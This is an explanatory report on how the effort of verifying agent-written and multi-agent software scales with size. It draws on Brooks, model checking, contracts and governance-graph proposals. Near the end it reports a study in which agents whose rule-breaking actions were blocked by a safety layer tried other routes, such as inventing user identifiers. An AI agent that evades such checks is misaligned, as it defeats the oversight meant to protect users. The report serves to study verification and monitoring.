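# Does the effort of checking agentic software grow faster than the software itself?

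## What counts as system size and as checking effort

Agentic software is software that AI agents write or that consists of interacting AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, such as searching a database, editing a file or sending a message, and then uses the result to choose the next one. Agents now produce code faster than people can read it, so much of the difficulty in software engineering has moved from writing programs to checking that they work.

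Engineers disagree about how the effort of checking agentic software grows as systems get larger. Some expect it to grow faster than the software, because every new part can disturb the existing ones. Others think good structure keeps the work per part roughly constant. Some think people will always have to do checking in proportion to what agents build, however able the agents become, while others expect machines to take over most of the checking. Some of this disagreement is about facts, but a good deal of it arises because people count different things as size and effort.

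### Two senses of agentic software

*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 355 papers, separates "software engineering for Agents", where the agent is the product, from "Agents for software engineering", where the agent does the programming. A payroll program that an agent wrote is agentic only in the second sense. Once released, it is ordinary code, and the same input normally gives the same output. A help desk run by three cooperating agents is agentic in the first sense, even if people wrote all its code, and its behaviour can vary from one run to the next.

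Writers often don't distinguish software written by agents from software made of agents. *Agentic Software* (2026) adopts a definition of "agentic engineering" in which agents are team members who carry software through to delivery, then extends the term to building and governing agents that are themselves software. Many real systems are both, but the distinction still matters for checking. Agent-written software is hard to check mainly because there is so much of it, while multi-agent software is hard to check because of how the agents affect each other at run time, so a finding about one may not hold for the other.

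### Three agents that pass their tests and fail together

An online shop might run on three agents. An ordering agent receives a customer's request, calls a stock agent to reserve the item and calls a payment agent to charge the card. The stock agent releases the reservation after ten minutes unless the ordering agent has confirmed the sale. The payment agent keeps trying for thirty minutes when a bank is slow. The ordering agent confirms a sale once it has received both a reservation notice and a payment notice. The developers test each agent alone, and all three pass.

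One afternoon the bank takes twenty minutes to answer. By then the stock agent has released the last item and sold it to somebody else. The payment goes through, and the ordering agent now has both notices, so it confirms the sale. The customer has paid for something the shop cannot ship, even though each agent did what its developers designed it to do.

Each agent here is a component, which *Standard Glossary of Terms Used in Software Testing Release Notes* (Hamburg and Born, 2021) defines as a part of a system that can be tested in isolation. An interaction occurs when what one component does depends on what another did. The payment agent's delay determined whether the stock agent released the item, although those two agents never exchange a message. A specification is a statement of correct behaviour. The shop had one for each agent but none for the whole system, such as "never charge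 for an item that cannot be shipped". The result was an emergent fault, a failure that arises from how components combine even though each meets its own specification.

Tests of single components miss such faults because, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, a test of one agent fixes everything the agent receives, including messages from other agents, and checks what comes out. Whoever tests the payment agent supplies a valid order and has no reason to consider that the reservation might have lapsed. ISTQB's *Certified Tester Foundation Level Syllabus* (2024), a standard text for professional testers, therefore puts integration testing after component testing. Integration testing runs components together and examines their interfaces and interactions. System testing then examines the behaviour of the whole product. A contract, which states what a component guarantees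 if its surroundings meet certain assumptions, can sometimes expose the problem earlier. If the stock agent's contract had included the condition "provided that confirmation arrives within ten minutes", a reader could have seen the clash with a thirty-minute payment window without running anything.

The shop is invented, but similar cases appear in the literature. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, use the illustration of a delivery-routing agent and an inventory agent that issue conflicting shipment instructions. *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026) provides observed cases, from a classification of 1,440 failed checks on software built by teams of coding agents. In some of them, one agent had broken a contract, so another agent's correct work got no credit. Missing functionality was a larger problem, though, and no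 single cause dominated, so emergent faults are only part of what checkers must look for.

Checking the shop also requires an oracle, which Barr, Harman and colleagues define in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour. They allow for partial oracles, which can judge only some cases. A script that compares the day's charges with the day's shipments is a partial oracle for the shop. It would catch the charge for the missing item, but it could not judge whether the ordering agent had understood what the customer wanted. Where no script can decide, a person has to, and the effort of testing then depends more on how many results a person can judge than on how many tests a machine can run.

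### The scaling exponent

Verification effort is the work of establishing that a system does what it should. The scaling exponent is the number *a* in the formula

effort = *c* × size^*a*

If *a* is 1, doubling the system's size doubles the checking effort. Growth is superlinear when *a* is above 1, meaning each added part takes more effort to check than the last, and sublinear when *a* is below 1. The coefficient *c* is the checking effort per unit before scale has any effect.

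Small differences in *a* lead to large differences in checking effort as a system grows. The table shows this for a system that grows from 10 components to 100, under five assumptions about what checkers have to cover.

| Work grows with | At 10 components | At 100 components | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components, *n* | 10 | 100 | 10 times |
| *n* log *n* (base 10) | 10 | 200 | 20 times |
| *n* to the power 1.7 | 50 | 2,512 | about 50 times |
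| Pairs of components, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 | 45 | 4,950 | 110 times |
| Joint states, if each component has two | 1,024 | about 10^30 | about 10^27 times |

The number of joint states has no scaling exponent, because 2^*n* eventually outgrows every fixed power of *n*. None of these rows is a forecast of checking effort, since a pair of components can exist without anyone needing to test it. ISTQB's syllabus treats it as a basic principle that testing everything is impossible except in trivial cases.

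Measuring *a* on real projects is harder than defining it. Jørgensen and Kitchenham, in *Interpretation problems related to the use of regression models*, cite a survey of twelve studies of total development effort whose exponents run from 0.66 to 1.49, eight of them below 1. They then show that the result can depend on whether an analyst fits effort as a power of size or size as a power of effort. If the data lay exactly on a curve, one exponent would be the reciprocal of the other. With scatter, the product of the two equals the squared correlation between the logarithms of effort and size. If that correlation is 0.8, both exponents can be 0.8. The first fit then implies that a tenfold larger system takes 6.3 times the effort, while the second implies about 18 times. Because the same projects can appear to show either savings from scale or penalties for it, a published exponent slightly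 above or below 1 is weak evidence for either by itself.

### Choosing a measure of size

*Verification Complexity*, a company note from ThinkNimble Research, states that verification complexity grows exponentially with the number of interconnected components. It does not define a unit for complexity, so the claim cannot be tested.

How fast checking effort grows depends on how size is measured. Suppose that a team spends one hour on every pair of components. Going from 10 components to 100 raises its work from 45 hours to 4,950, which is quadratic growth in the number of components, with an exponent of about 2. If every pair interacts, the same work is exactly linear in the number of interactions. Measured against joint states, the exponent is below 0.1, because the hours multiply by 110 while the states, if each component has two, multiply by about 10^27. So if "complexity" means the number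 of interactions, effort that is quadratic in components is proportional to complexity, and two people who seem to contradict each other may both be right.

Lines of code are the easiest measure of size to obtain and probably the worst one for agent-written software. Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, warns that they are easy to inflate. Suppose a large system has ten times as many components as a small one, and an agent writes three times as many lines per component in the large system. The code then grows 30-fold instead of tenfold, and the exponent for pairwise checking drops from 2 to about 1.4, although the checking takes just as much effort. The line count also depends on the programming language. The *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (USC Center for Software Engineering, 2000), which describes a widely known method for estimating the cost of software projects, also accepts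 function points, a measure of what a program does for its users. Its conversion table equates one function point with 128 lines of C or 53 lines of Java.

Component count is closer to how engineers think about a design, but it depends on where they draw the boundaries. Merging two agents into one removes a component and hides their interaction inside it. Interaction count is closest to the source of emergent faults. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points out that the couplings between agents emerge as the system runs, whereas designers of conventional components specify the interface in advance. Interaction count is therefore the hardest measure to obtain for multi-agent software. State count matters mainly for methods that must account for every possible configuration. Component count is the most natural default for this report's question,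 provided that the components stay roughly similar in size.

### Human hours, computation and elapsed time

Effort needs a unit as well, and human hours, computation and elapsed time can grow at quite different rates in one and the same project. The COCOMO II manual's example is an average project of 100,000 lines with an exponent of 1.15. It takes 587 person-months, but about 20 people share the work and finish in 30 calendar months. By the manual's formulas, a project ten times larger would take 14 times the person-months and only 2.4 times the calendar time. Labour grows superlinearly there while the schedule grows sublinearly. (These figures cover all of development, of which checking is a part.)

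Agents make it possible to replace human checking effort with computation. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) proposes that people review only the specifications at module boundaries, while agents write the code together with machine-checked proofs. The paper estimates that this would cut human review attention by more than 90%, but it has not measured that saving. It did measure the computing cost on five components written in Rust. Having the agent specify and verify its own code raised that cost every time, by a factor of up to 2.9. If the estimate is right, checking would take far fewer reviewer hours but increase computing bills, so whether checking effort rises or falls depends on which of these a team counts.

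Checking effort can be measured in very different units. *SpecAgent* (2026), a system in which agents write formal specifications for C programs, needed on average 28 minutes and about 26 runs of a verification tool per program. The paper compares this with a real project, a parser for security certificates, whose specification and proof took five calendar months of manual effort. Because the programs differ, the comparison cannot be used to convert machine effort into human effort. Bhati's "Verification Tax" combines automated test runs, reviewer time, security analysis, rework and the cost of failures that slip through into one total. A finance department needs that total, but it does not show whether human hours grow along with machine hours, which is what matters if people are the scarce resource.

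### When the coefficient matters more than the exponent

At the finite sizes of real systems, effort depends on the constant multiplier in the scaling formula as well as the exponent. Debates about scaling tend to focus on the exponent because a larger one always leads to more effort once systems are large enough. The COCOMO II manual's exponents range from 0.91 for the most favourable projects to 1.226 for the least favourable, which at 100,000 lines is the difference between 194 and 832 person-months. A team with the worst exponent could offset this difference at that size by cutting its multiplier to a little under a quarter of its original value.

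Agents may cut the coefficient by much more. Suppose manual checking takes one hour per component, with an exponent of 1, and an automated method has an exponent of 1.7 but a coefficient a hundred times lower. The automated method takes less time up to about 720 components. That limit falls to 27 components if the coefficient is only ten times lower, and rises to about 19,000 if it is a thousand times lower. For most purposes, a manager with 200 components should care more about the coefficient than the exponent.

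Reducing the effort per check does not change how total effort scales with system size. At an exponent of 1.7, each further tenfold growth in size increases effort five times as much as linear checking would, so the team must cut the effort per check by another factor of five to offset the difference. Tools have improved so quickly that such savings may well continue, but they can make comparisons across years misleading. Someone who compares a small system from 2024 with a large one from 2026 will see effort rise slowly and may credit the architecture, when the actual reason is that each check took less effort by 2026.

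### Effort needed and effort spent

The hours a team records may differ from the hours the system required. If the shop grows from 3 agents to 30 and its two testers still work forty hours a week, recorded effort has an exponent of zero, but that doesn't mean the larger shop is as well checked as the smaller one.

This gap is likely when teams are under pressure. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) describes a queue that forms whenever agents generate changes faster than people can verify them. As the queue grows, the person responsible has more reason to rely on summaries and approve changes quickly. In the essay *Agentics*, Clifford, a practising engineer, uses the term "verification debt" for checking that a team skips now and has to make up for later, when the codebase is harder to reason about. Teams can also spend effort that achieves little. Bhati cites an experiment in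 which prompting coding agents to write more or fewer tests did not significantly change task outcomes.

A claim about how checking scales must therefore name a level of assurance and hold it fixed. If the shop's owners want 95% confidence that fewer than one order in 10,000 goes wrong, about 30,000 randomly chosen orders without a failure are enough. The number is the same for three agents or three hundred, as long as the orders resemble real trade, an oracle can judge each one and nobody changes the system during testing. If the owners want a guarantee that no sequence of events can ever charge a customer for a missing item, no number of sampled orders is enough, and the checking effort depends on how many ways the agents can affect one another.

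## The case that checking grows faster than the system

People who expect checking to outgrow software usually start by pointing out that any system has far more combinations of parts than parts, and that any combination can contain a fault. ThinkNimble Research takes the most extreme position, that modular design, tests, type systems and proofs can delay the point at which checking becomes the main constraint but can never remove it. The company asserts this without measuring it. Better-supported versions of the argument come from project management and the theory of automatic verification.

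### Brooks's count of channels

Fred Brooks worked on IBM's OS/360 operating system, which occupied more than 1,000 people at its peak. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he explained why adding programmers to a late project makes it later. Every newcomer needs training, and that effort grows in proportion to headcount, but the effort of communication grows faster. If each part of a task needs separate coordination with every other part, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of workers to keep in agreement. Meetings of three or more people add to this, and Brooks later counted almost 2^*n* possible teams that might need to coordinate. Ten people form 45 pairs and just over 1,000 groups of two or more.

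Brooks was counting people, but his count bears on checking because he regarded system debugging largely as repairing the effects of miscommunication. His rule of thumb gave half of a project's schedule to testing and only a sixth to coding. Two programmers who understand an interface differently will write incompatible components, and somebody has to find the mismatch. If the number of misunderstandings grows with the number of pairs of programmers, so will the number of faults they cause.

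The same reasoning can apply to software components, since two parts that share data, timing or a resource can clash whoever wrote them. Some of Brooks's figures are consistent with this. In one set of measurements, a programmer working alone finished a program half the size in less than a quarter of the time, so effort grew faster than the square of program size. Brooks warned, though, that the problems weren't strictly comparable. He also cites two studies of larger programs in which effort grew roughly as the number of instructions to the power 1.5. At that rate, a program ten times larger would take about 32 times the work. Joel Aron of IBM compared nine large systems by the amount of interaction among programmers and system parts. Output was 10,000 instructions per person-year where interactions were very few and 1,500 where they were many. However, Aron's figures leave out system testing,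 and none of these studies isolates the effort of checking.

Several writers now apply Brooks's count to AI agents. Nielsen (2026), in *The Mythical Agent-Month*, quotes the programmer Jason Gorman, who says the explosion in lines of communication "applies whether those team members are human or AI". Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, similarly count the handshakes agents use to verify one another's identity. If every agent connects to every other, the number of handshakes grows with the square of the number of agents. Casado and Nagaraj (2026), an investor and a business-school professor, disagree, arguing in *Fortune* that AI repeals Brooks's law.

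*Multi-agentic Software Development is a Distributed Systems Problem*, by the verification researcher kirancodes, argues that it is a mistake to answer worries about coordination by waiting a few months for better models. A request such as "an app to track recipes" fits many different programs, so agents that each build part of the app must agree on one interpretation while they work. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that if messages can take arbitrarily long and one process may crash, no deterministic procedure can guarantee that the others reach agreement. Lamport, Shostak and Pease had proved in 1982 that agreement is impossible once a third or more of the participants misbehave arbitrarily, and kirancodes likens an agent that misreads the request to such a participant. Neither theorem depends on how clever the participants are, so on this view smarter agents may reduce the constant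 factors in the effort of coordinating but cannot remove the limits.

These theorems are good evidence that coordination will remain a problem, but little evidence of how the problem grows. The 1982 limit is a proportion, so ten agents can tolerate three that misread the request and a hundred can tolerate 33. The 1985 result no longer holds once a system can put an upper limit on message delays. Both theorems are also about reaching agreement, not checking. kirancodes recommends tests and static analysis as a remedy because they turn a hidden misreading into a visible failure.

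### State explosion

The main mathematical argument that checking grows faster than the system comes from model checking, an automatic technique for deciding whether a system with a finite number of states has a given property. In *Model Checking*, Clarke recalls proposing the technique in the early 1980s with his students Emerson and Sistla. Queille and Sifakis independently developed a similar one.

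An engineer first describes each component as a set of states and the steps that lead from one to another. A stock agent might be idle, holding an item or releasing it. The engineer then writes the property to be checked in a temporal logic, a notation for stating that something always holds, eventually happens or holds until something else happens. The model checker works through every state the whole system can reach. If it finds a violation, it returns the sequence of steps that led there.

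A state of the whole system consists of the states of all its components at one moment, so the number of joint states is the product of the numbers of local states. This growth is called the state explosion problem. Five agents with ten states each have 50 local states between them but 100,000 joint states. A sixth agent adds ten local states and 900,000 joint ones. Ten agents have 100 local states and 10 billion joint ones. A checker that checked a million joint states per second would finish with five agents in a tenth of a second and with ten in under three hours, but fifteen would take it about 32 years. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only three more agents in the same time.

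Agents that run at the same time can also order their steps in many ways. Suppose each agent passes through its ten states in a fixed sequence, in nine steps, and nothing determines whose step comes next. Two agents can then interleave their steps in 48,620 ways, and five agents in about 2 × 10^28. A model checker doesn't have to follow each ordering separately, because many of them pass through the same joint states, and five agents still have only 100,000 of those. But each test run of the system exercises only one ordering. The online shop with three agents failed only when the stock agent released the item before the bank answered, an ordering that no test with a fast bank would have produced.

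Ten states per agent is also a very low estimate for language models. Mirto and colleagues find that classical methods for verifying multi-agent systems only partly transfer to language-model agents, because the methods assume bounded programs with finite vocabularies, while these agents exchange open-ended text and follow learned policies. A message of 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^470 possible forms, and although nearly all of them are nonsense, nobody has a list of the meaningful ones.

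### The cost of checking several agents at once

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in language-model agents. They also collected results on how the cost of checking grows with the length of an agent's plan, meaning its sequence of actions, and with the number of agents. The main ones are these:

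| What the method checks | Cost as the plan or model grows | Cost as agents are added | Reported limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action as it happens, against fixed rules | Constant per action | Not evaluated beyond one agent | Milliseconds per rule |
| One agent's plan, against a temporal-logic formula | Proportional to the model, exponential in the formula's length | Does not apply | 5 to 30 actions |
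| A workflow graph fixed in advance | Proportional to the graph's size times the rule's size | Single-agent workflows only | 5,000 nodes in under a second |
| Several agents composed into one system | Polynomial in the model | PSPACE-complete | Not evaluated |
| What a group of agents can guarantee, if all see everything | Polynomial in the model and the formula | Polynomial | Not evaluated |
| What a group can guarantee, if agents see only part but remember everything they saw | Undecidable | Undecidable | Does not apply |

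PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, with a polynomial amount of memory, meaning an amount that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class, and all known methods for solving one need exponential time in the worst case. Here the input describes the separate components, such as the 50 local states of the five agents. For some systems, then, no known method does fundamentally better than working through something like the 100,000 joint states.

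The last two rows of the table concern what a group of agents can bring about whatever everyone else does, which can be expressed in alternating-time temporal logic (ATL). For the shop, one might ask whether the stock and payment agents together can ensure that no customer ever pays for a missing item, however slow the bank is. If every agent sees the full state of the system, a program can answer such questions in polynomial time.

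"Polynomial" in this table means that the work is polynomial in the size of the full structure of joint states and moves. For agents like those in the example, that structure has 100,000 states with five agents and 10 billion with ten. Even a method whose work is only proportional to the size of the structure would do 100,000 times as much after the number of agents doubled from five to ten. Checking a composed system is also polynomial in the number of joint states, so part of the apparent gap between the two rows comes from measuring size differently.

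When agents see only part of the state and can base their actions on everything they have observed so far, the checking problem becomes undecidable, which means no program can give a correct yes or no for every system and every property, even with unlimited time. *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (Dima and Ţiplea, 2011) contains the first published formal proof. Other researchers had announced the result earlier, based on unpublished work.

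The proof starts from an arbitrary Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and builds a game with three agents around it. One agent only chooses which branch the game follows. The other two try to keep the game in states labelled "ok" forever, and each of them can see only one signal. An agent must act the same way in any two histories that look the same to it. Dima and Ţiplea arrange the signals so that this requirement makes the two agents pass information along the machine's tape, cell by cell. They can stay in "ok" states only by acting out the machine's computation, which they can do forever exactly when the machine never halts. A program that could always determine whether the two agents have a winning strategy could therefore determine whether any computation halts, which Turing showed is impossible.

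Dantas and colleagues consider this the realistic case for language-model agents, because such agents don't observe each other's internal reasoning. Each has only its own transcript and what others send it. In the shop, if the notices carry no times, the ordering agent's record shows a reservation notice followed by a payment notice for both the failed sale and a good one, so any rule it follows must treat the two sales alike.

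The undecidability theorem is weak evidence about growth, however, because it already applies with three agents, so the difficulty doesn't build up as a system gets larger. It also concerns whether any successful strategy exists, which is a question for designers. A tester needs to know whether finished agents behave correctly, and a model checker can determine that, given enough time, if each agent has finitely many states. Real agents also have limited memory, although files and databases can make the limit very large. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall*, proved that the problem becomes decidable when observation is hierarchical, meaning that the agents can be ranked so that each sees at least as much as the next. Solving it may still be slow, but the result shows that who can see what matters as much as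 how many agents there are.

The table's multi-agent rows are also untested on this kind of software. Both multi-agent verification studies in the review by Dantas and colleagues treat the whole system as a single machine, and neither covers what groups of agents can guarantee. Each single-agent figure comes from one study.

### Glass's rule

The software engineer Robert Glass popularised a rule that seems to quantify this growth. In *Sorting out Software Complexity*, published in Communications of the ACM, he states that every 25% increase in a problem's complexity brings a 100% increase in the complexity of the software that solves it. He calls the growth exponential and the finding "pretty ironclad".

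If the rule held at every scale, the exponent *a* would have to satisfy 1.25^*a* = 2, which gives about 3.1. A problem ten times as complex would then need a solution almost 1,300 times as complex. Even if checking effort grew only in proportion to the solution's complexity, it would grow as roughly the cube of the problem's complexity. But a constant exponent describes a power law, and Glass used the word "exponential", which describes much steeper growth. A single doubling fits both curves equally well, but they differ greatly over a larger range. If the solution doubled each time the problem grew by a quarter of its *original* complexity, a tenfold problem would involve 36 doublings and a solution about 69 billion times as complex.

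The only evidence for the rule that a 25% increase in problem complexity doubles programming complexity is one experiment, which found a single doubling. Glass had forgotten where the rule came from, and almost nobody he asked remembered, even among the best-known people in the field. The source was eventually found. *An Experiment on Unit Increase in Problem Complexity* (Woodfield, 1979) reports that eighteen graduate students programmed two versions of the same small algorithm, one 25% more complex than the other. Woodfield compared eight characteristics of their programs with the values a formula predicted, and found very good agreement and a doubling of programming complexity.

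The experiment covered one step in complexity, on one algorithm small enough for a student exercise. Extending the result to systems with hundreds of components means applying the same ratio dozens of times beyond the one case where anyone observed it. The experiment also measured the complexity of programs, not the work of checking them. Glass's column pairs the rule with a second one, that explicit requirements multiply by 50 or more during design, but he could find no source for it. He thought the two findings supported each other, but a figure he couldn't trace can't add much support to a small experiment.

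### Possible interactions and actual ones

Brooks gave his formula for the case where every part must coordinate with every other, and he wrote that the purpose of organisation is to reduce the number of pairs that need coordination. He favoured a proposal by Harlan Mills to build software in "surgical" teams of ten, in which one chief programmer designs and writes the code while the others support the work. A project of 200 people would then need to coordinate only its 20 chief programmers, which reduces the possible pairs from 19,900 to 190.

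If each component interacts with at most six others, *n* components have at most 3*n* interactions, and the work of checking them grows at most linearly with *n*. Counting possible pairs therefore doesn't show that checking must grow faster than the system. That would require evidence that the number of interactions needing their own check grows faster than the number of components.

A diagram of intended connections can also understate what a checker has to consider. A diagram of the online shop would have two lines, from the ordering agent to each of the others, but the fault arose between the stock and payment agents. All three possible pairs interacted, which matches the number given by Brooks's formula. Three agents are too few to support a general law, but the case shows why counting messages or declared interfaces can miss interactions, particularly where agents depend on the same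 clock, account or stock of goods.

### Worst cases and adequate checks

A complexity class describes the hardest systems, and engineers seldom need to check those. *State Explosion Problem and Formal Verification*, a blog post by singularitykchen (2021), summarises four remedies from a survey by Clarke and colleagues. Binary decision diagrams represent whole sets of states at once, and in practice are often exponentially smaller than a list of the states. Partial order reduction skips redundant orderings of independent steps, since their order makes no difference. If the five agents in the earlier example never affected one another, a checker could examine one ordering instead of 2 × 10^28. Abstraction refinement starts with a coarse model and adds detail only where the property being checked requires it. Bounded model checking looks for violations within a limited number of steps.

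These methods have extended model checking well beyond small examples, and Clarke reports successful use on computer hardware and communication protocols, which have precise, finite descriptions. AgentProof, the tool behind the 5,000-node result in the table, likewise needs a finite workflow graph fixed in advance, but many agents plan as they go. The theory allows for checking well-behaved agent systems with little effort, but it doesn't give a builder a way to determine whether a particular system is well behaved.

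Engineers also ship software they have not checked exhaustively, and did so long before AI. *FLARE* (2026), a testing tool for multi-agent systems, is based on the premise that nobody can enumerate everything such a system might do. It uses coverage-guided fuzzing, which generates many inputs and favours those that reach behaviour earlier inputs missed. Without such a tool, developers often test very little. In the paper's example, an application that uses four agents to make short videos, they tend to write only one or two test cases for the main function. A wide range of adequate checking lies between running two tests and testing every possible behaviour, and theorems about exhaustive search don't determine how the effort of such checking grows.

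For some goals, the effort of checking need not grow at all, as with the random sample of orders for the shop. A monitor that compares each action with fixed rules likewise takes the same effort per action however long the plan becomes, but it checks each action only in isolation. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents handling customer transactions in which a safety layer blocked up to 94% of rule-breaking actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. When the layer blocked one route, the agents tried others, for example by inventing user identifiers.

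That study used two fairly small open-weight models, nobody has replicated its figures, and Dantas and colleagues give it their lowest rating for certainty. Stronger models may well do better. Still, its result is a reason to doubt that a constant amount of checking per action is enough to establish that a whole task is safe.

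## The case that good structure keeps checking in proportion

Designers decide how many of the possible pairs of parts in a system interact, and people who think checking can stay in proportion to software start from that choice. In *The Humble Programmer*, his 1972 Turing Award lecture, Dijkstra discussed a supposed law that the effort of designing a program grows with the square of its length. Nobody had proved the law, and he had looked for a fundamental reason for it and found none. He concluded that with suitable abstraction, the effort of understanding a program need only grow in proportion to its length.

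Dijkstra's note *On Understanding Programs* describes a program that makes *N* choices in a row, each of the form "if this condition holds, do one thing, otherwise do another". Someone who checks every route through it has to examine 2^*N* routes of *N* steps each. But if they first establish that both branches of each choice achieve the same stated result, they need only 2*N* steps for the branches and *N* more to follow the results in sequence. For twenty choices, that is 60 steps instead of about 21 million. The saving depends on later choices being able to rely on the stated result whichever branch ran. If choice 15 works only after particular branches of choices 3 and 9, the reader has to track combinations again.

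### Information hiding

In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) asked how to divide a program so that people can study it one module at a time. The systems people most often cited as problem cases were already highly modular, so using modules was not enough.

His example was a program that takes lines of text, rotates each line by repeatedly moving its first word to the end, and lists all the rotations alphabetically. Most programmers would give each processing step its own module, as in a flowchart, and let all the modules read the same tables in memory. Parnas preferred to have each module hide one design decision from the others, a principle called information hiding. Only one module depends on how the program stores its lines, and the others call a function to get, say, the third character of the second word.

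He compared the two designs on five likely changes. Changing how characters are packed into memory would alter every module of the flowchart design but only one module of the information-hiding design. If each module leads to one such change a year, a flowchart system of 100 modules needs 10,000 module checks a year, while an information-hiding system needs 100. Yet the two designs could produce identical machine code, because they differ only in how they divide the program text and the work.

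The example is small enough that a good programmer could write the whole program in a week or two. Parnas found the information-hiding design easier to understand, but he called this a subjective judgment. That design still revealed too much by specifying the order in which rotations appear, which ruled out some later improvements. He classed this as a design error.

### Counting interactions when neighbours are few

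If each component interacts with at most *k* others, *n* components have at most *nk*/2 interactions, because each interaction involves two components. With six neighbours each, the limit is 3*n*, so 1,000 components have at most 3,000 interactions out of 499,500 possible pairs. If a component takes *p* hours to check and an interaction takes *q* hours, the total checking time is at most *n*(*p* + *kq*/2) hours, which is proportional to *n*.

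Checking effort stays proportional to the number of components, *n*, only while the number of neighbours each one has, *k*, stays fixed. If *k* grows with the square root of *n*, the effort grows as *n*^1.5, and if every component interacts with a fixed share of the others, it grows as *n*^2.

Checking pairs may not be enough either, because three components can fail together even when any two of them work. Limiting neighbours still helps, since 100 components with six neighbours each contain at most 1,500 linked groups of three, out of 161,700 possible groups of three. For any fixed group size, the count still grows linearly with *n*, although the multiplier rises quickly with group size. But some failures don't involve a fixed number of components. If a hundred agents form a circle and each waits for the next to act first, none of them ever acts. A test of any smaller group, with the missing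 neighbour simulated, would pass.

### Assume-guarantee contracts

Contracts let a checker examine one component without studying the inside of its neighbours. In the online shop, the ordering and payment agents can count as one component, the checkout. A workable pair of contracts might be:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Stock agent | A confirmation or cancellation arrives within ten minutes of a reservation | The item stays reserved until that message arrives |
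| Checkout | The item stays reserved until the checkout confirms or cancels | Within nine minutes of the reservation, the checkout either charges the card and confirms, or cancels without charging |

A tester can try the stock agent against a simulated checkout and the checkout against a simulated stock agent. The tester then only has to compare the two rows. Nine minutes is less than ten, so the checkout's guarantee satisfies the stock agent's assumption, provided that messages take under a minute to arrive. A system of *n* components therefore needs *n* component checks and one comparison per interaction, or at most *nk*/2 comparisons in total.

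*Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) sets out the underlying mathematics. An assumption *A* and a guarantee *G* are sets of possible histories, such as all the ways a sale could go. One contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less:

(*A*₁, *G*₁) refines (*A*₂, *G*₂) when *A*₁ ⊇ *A*₂ and *G*₁ ⊆ *G*₂

A new stock agent that holds items for fifteen minutes still meets the old contract, so the team has to retest only that agent. An operation called the quotient takes a contract for the whole system and a contract for one part, and gives the least demanding contract that the missing part must meet. A shop that buys its stock agent could use the quotient to work out what to require of the checkout.

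The contracts in the table are circular, since each component relies on the other, but they are sound because neither can fail first. The stock agent releases an item early only if ten minutes pass without a message, by which time the checkout has already missed its deadline. The checkout misses its deadline only if the reservation has already lapsed.

Without deadlines, circular contracts can be worthless. Suppose the stock agent guarantees that it will eventually ship the item if payment eventually arrives, and the checkout agent guarantees that it will eventually charge the customer if the item eventually ships. If both agents do nothing, they satisfy their contracts, because neither assumption ever comes true. A checker who accepted each guarantee as proof of the other contract's assumption would approve a shop that never sells anything. Circular reasoning is safe when what each component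 guarantees at any moment depends only on what the other did earlier.

### Small instances that settle every size

For some systems of identical components, checking effort need not grow at all. Emerson and Namjoshi (1995), in *Reasoning About Rings*, studied identical processes that form a ring and pass a single token around it in one direction. Holding the token might give a process permission to write to a shared file. For such rings, checking sizes up to a small limit, the cutoff, settles whether a property holds at every size. Namjoshi (1998), in *Ameliorating the State Explosion Problem*, lists the cutoffs by type of property:

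| What the property concerns | Example | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Each process | Every process that asks for access eventually gets it | 2 |
| Each process and the next | Neighbours never use a tool they share at the same time | 3 |
| Any two processes | No two processes write at the same time | 4 |
| Two neighbours and any other process | After one process acts, no other acts before its neighbour does | 5 |

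Because the ring is symmetric, the proof can focus on a few processes. Each stretch of ring between them behaves like a single process from outside, since the token enters at one end and later leaves at the other, so a checker can replace the stretch with one process. If each process has ten states, four of them have at most 10,000 joint states, and checking those can show whether a property holds for a ring of 4,000. The theorem holds only if processes use the token purely as a signal and always pass it on eventually. It doesn't cover properties that refer to the next step.

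No such method can work for all systems. Apt and Kozen (1986), in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems*, proved that whether a property holds at every size is undecidable in general. In their proof, as Namjoshi explains it, a ring of *n* processes simulates *n* steps of a Turing machine, so deciding whether a property holds at every size would again mean solving the halting problem. Namjoshi showed that the problem becomes undecidable for rings as soon as the token carries one bit of information.

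Particular systems can still be verified even though the general problem is undecidable. Namjoshi used a related method to verify an industry-standard protocol for sharing a wire in cars, for any number of connected units. *All for the Price of Few*, by Abdulla, Haziza and Holík, describes a technique that detects cutoffs during the check, for rings, trees and other layouts. Language-model agents exchange far more than one bit, so the ring theorem doesn't cover them, but it could cover the ordinary code around them. For example, if conventional software passes write access to a shared file from agent to agent, a proof about a small ring can cover that mechanism for any number of agents.

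### Checking one set of rules for many agents

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, make a similar argument about AI agents that may pursue goals of their own. They propose checking a fixed set of rules and sanctions, which they call a governance graph, rather than checking the agents themselves. In one version, an agent can be active, warned, fined or suspended. Its state determines what it may do, and observable signals, such as a suspicious price pattern, move it from one state to another. Every agent is subject to the same graph and has its own position in it.

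Checking *N* agents directly means checking each agent and every pair, which takes on the order of *N*² checks. Checking the graph takes work proportional to the square of its number of states, times the number of parameters per transition. A team does this once, then makes *N* observations to track which state each agent is in. For example, a graph with four states and five parameters per transition has 80 items to check, so 100 agents require 180 checks and observations in total, compared with 5,050 checks by the direct method. The graph method requires fewer in total with 14 or more agents.

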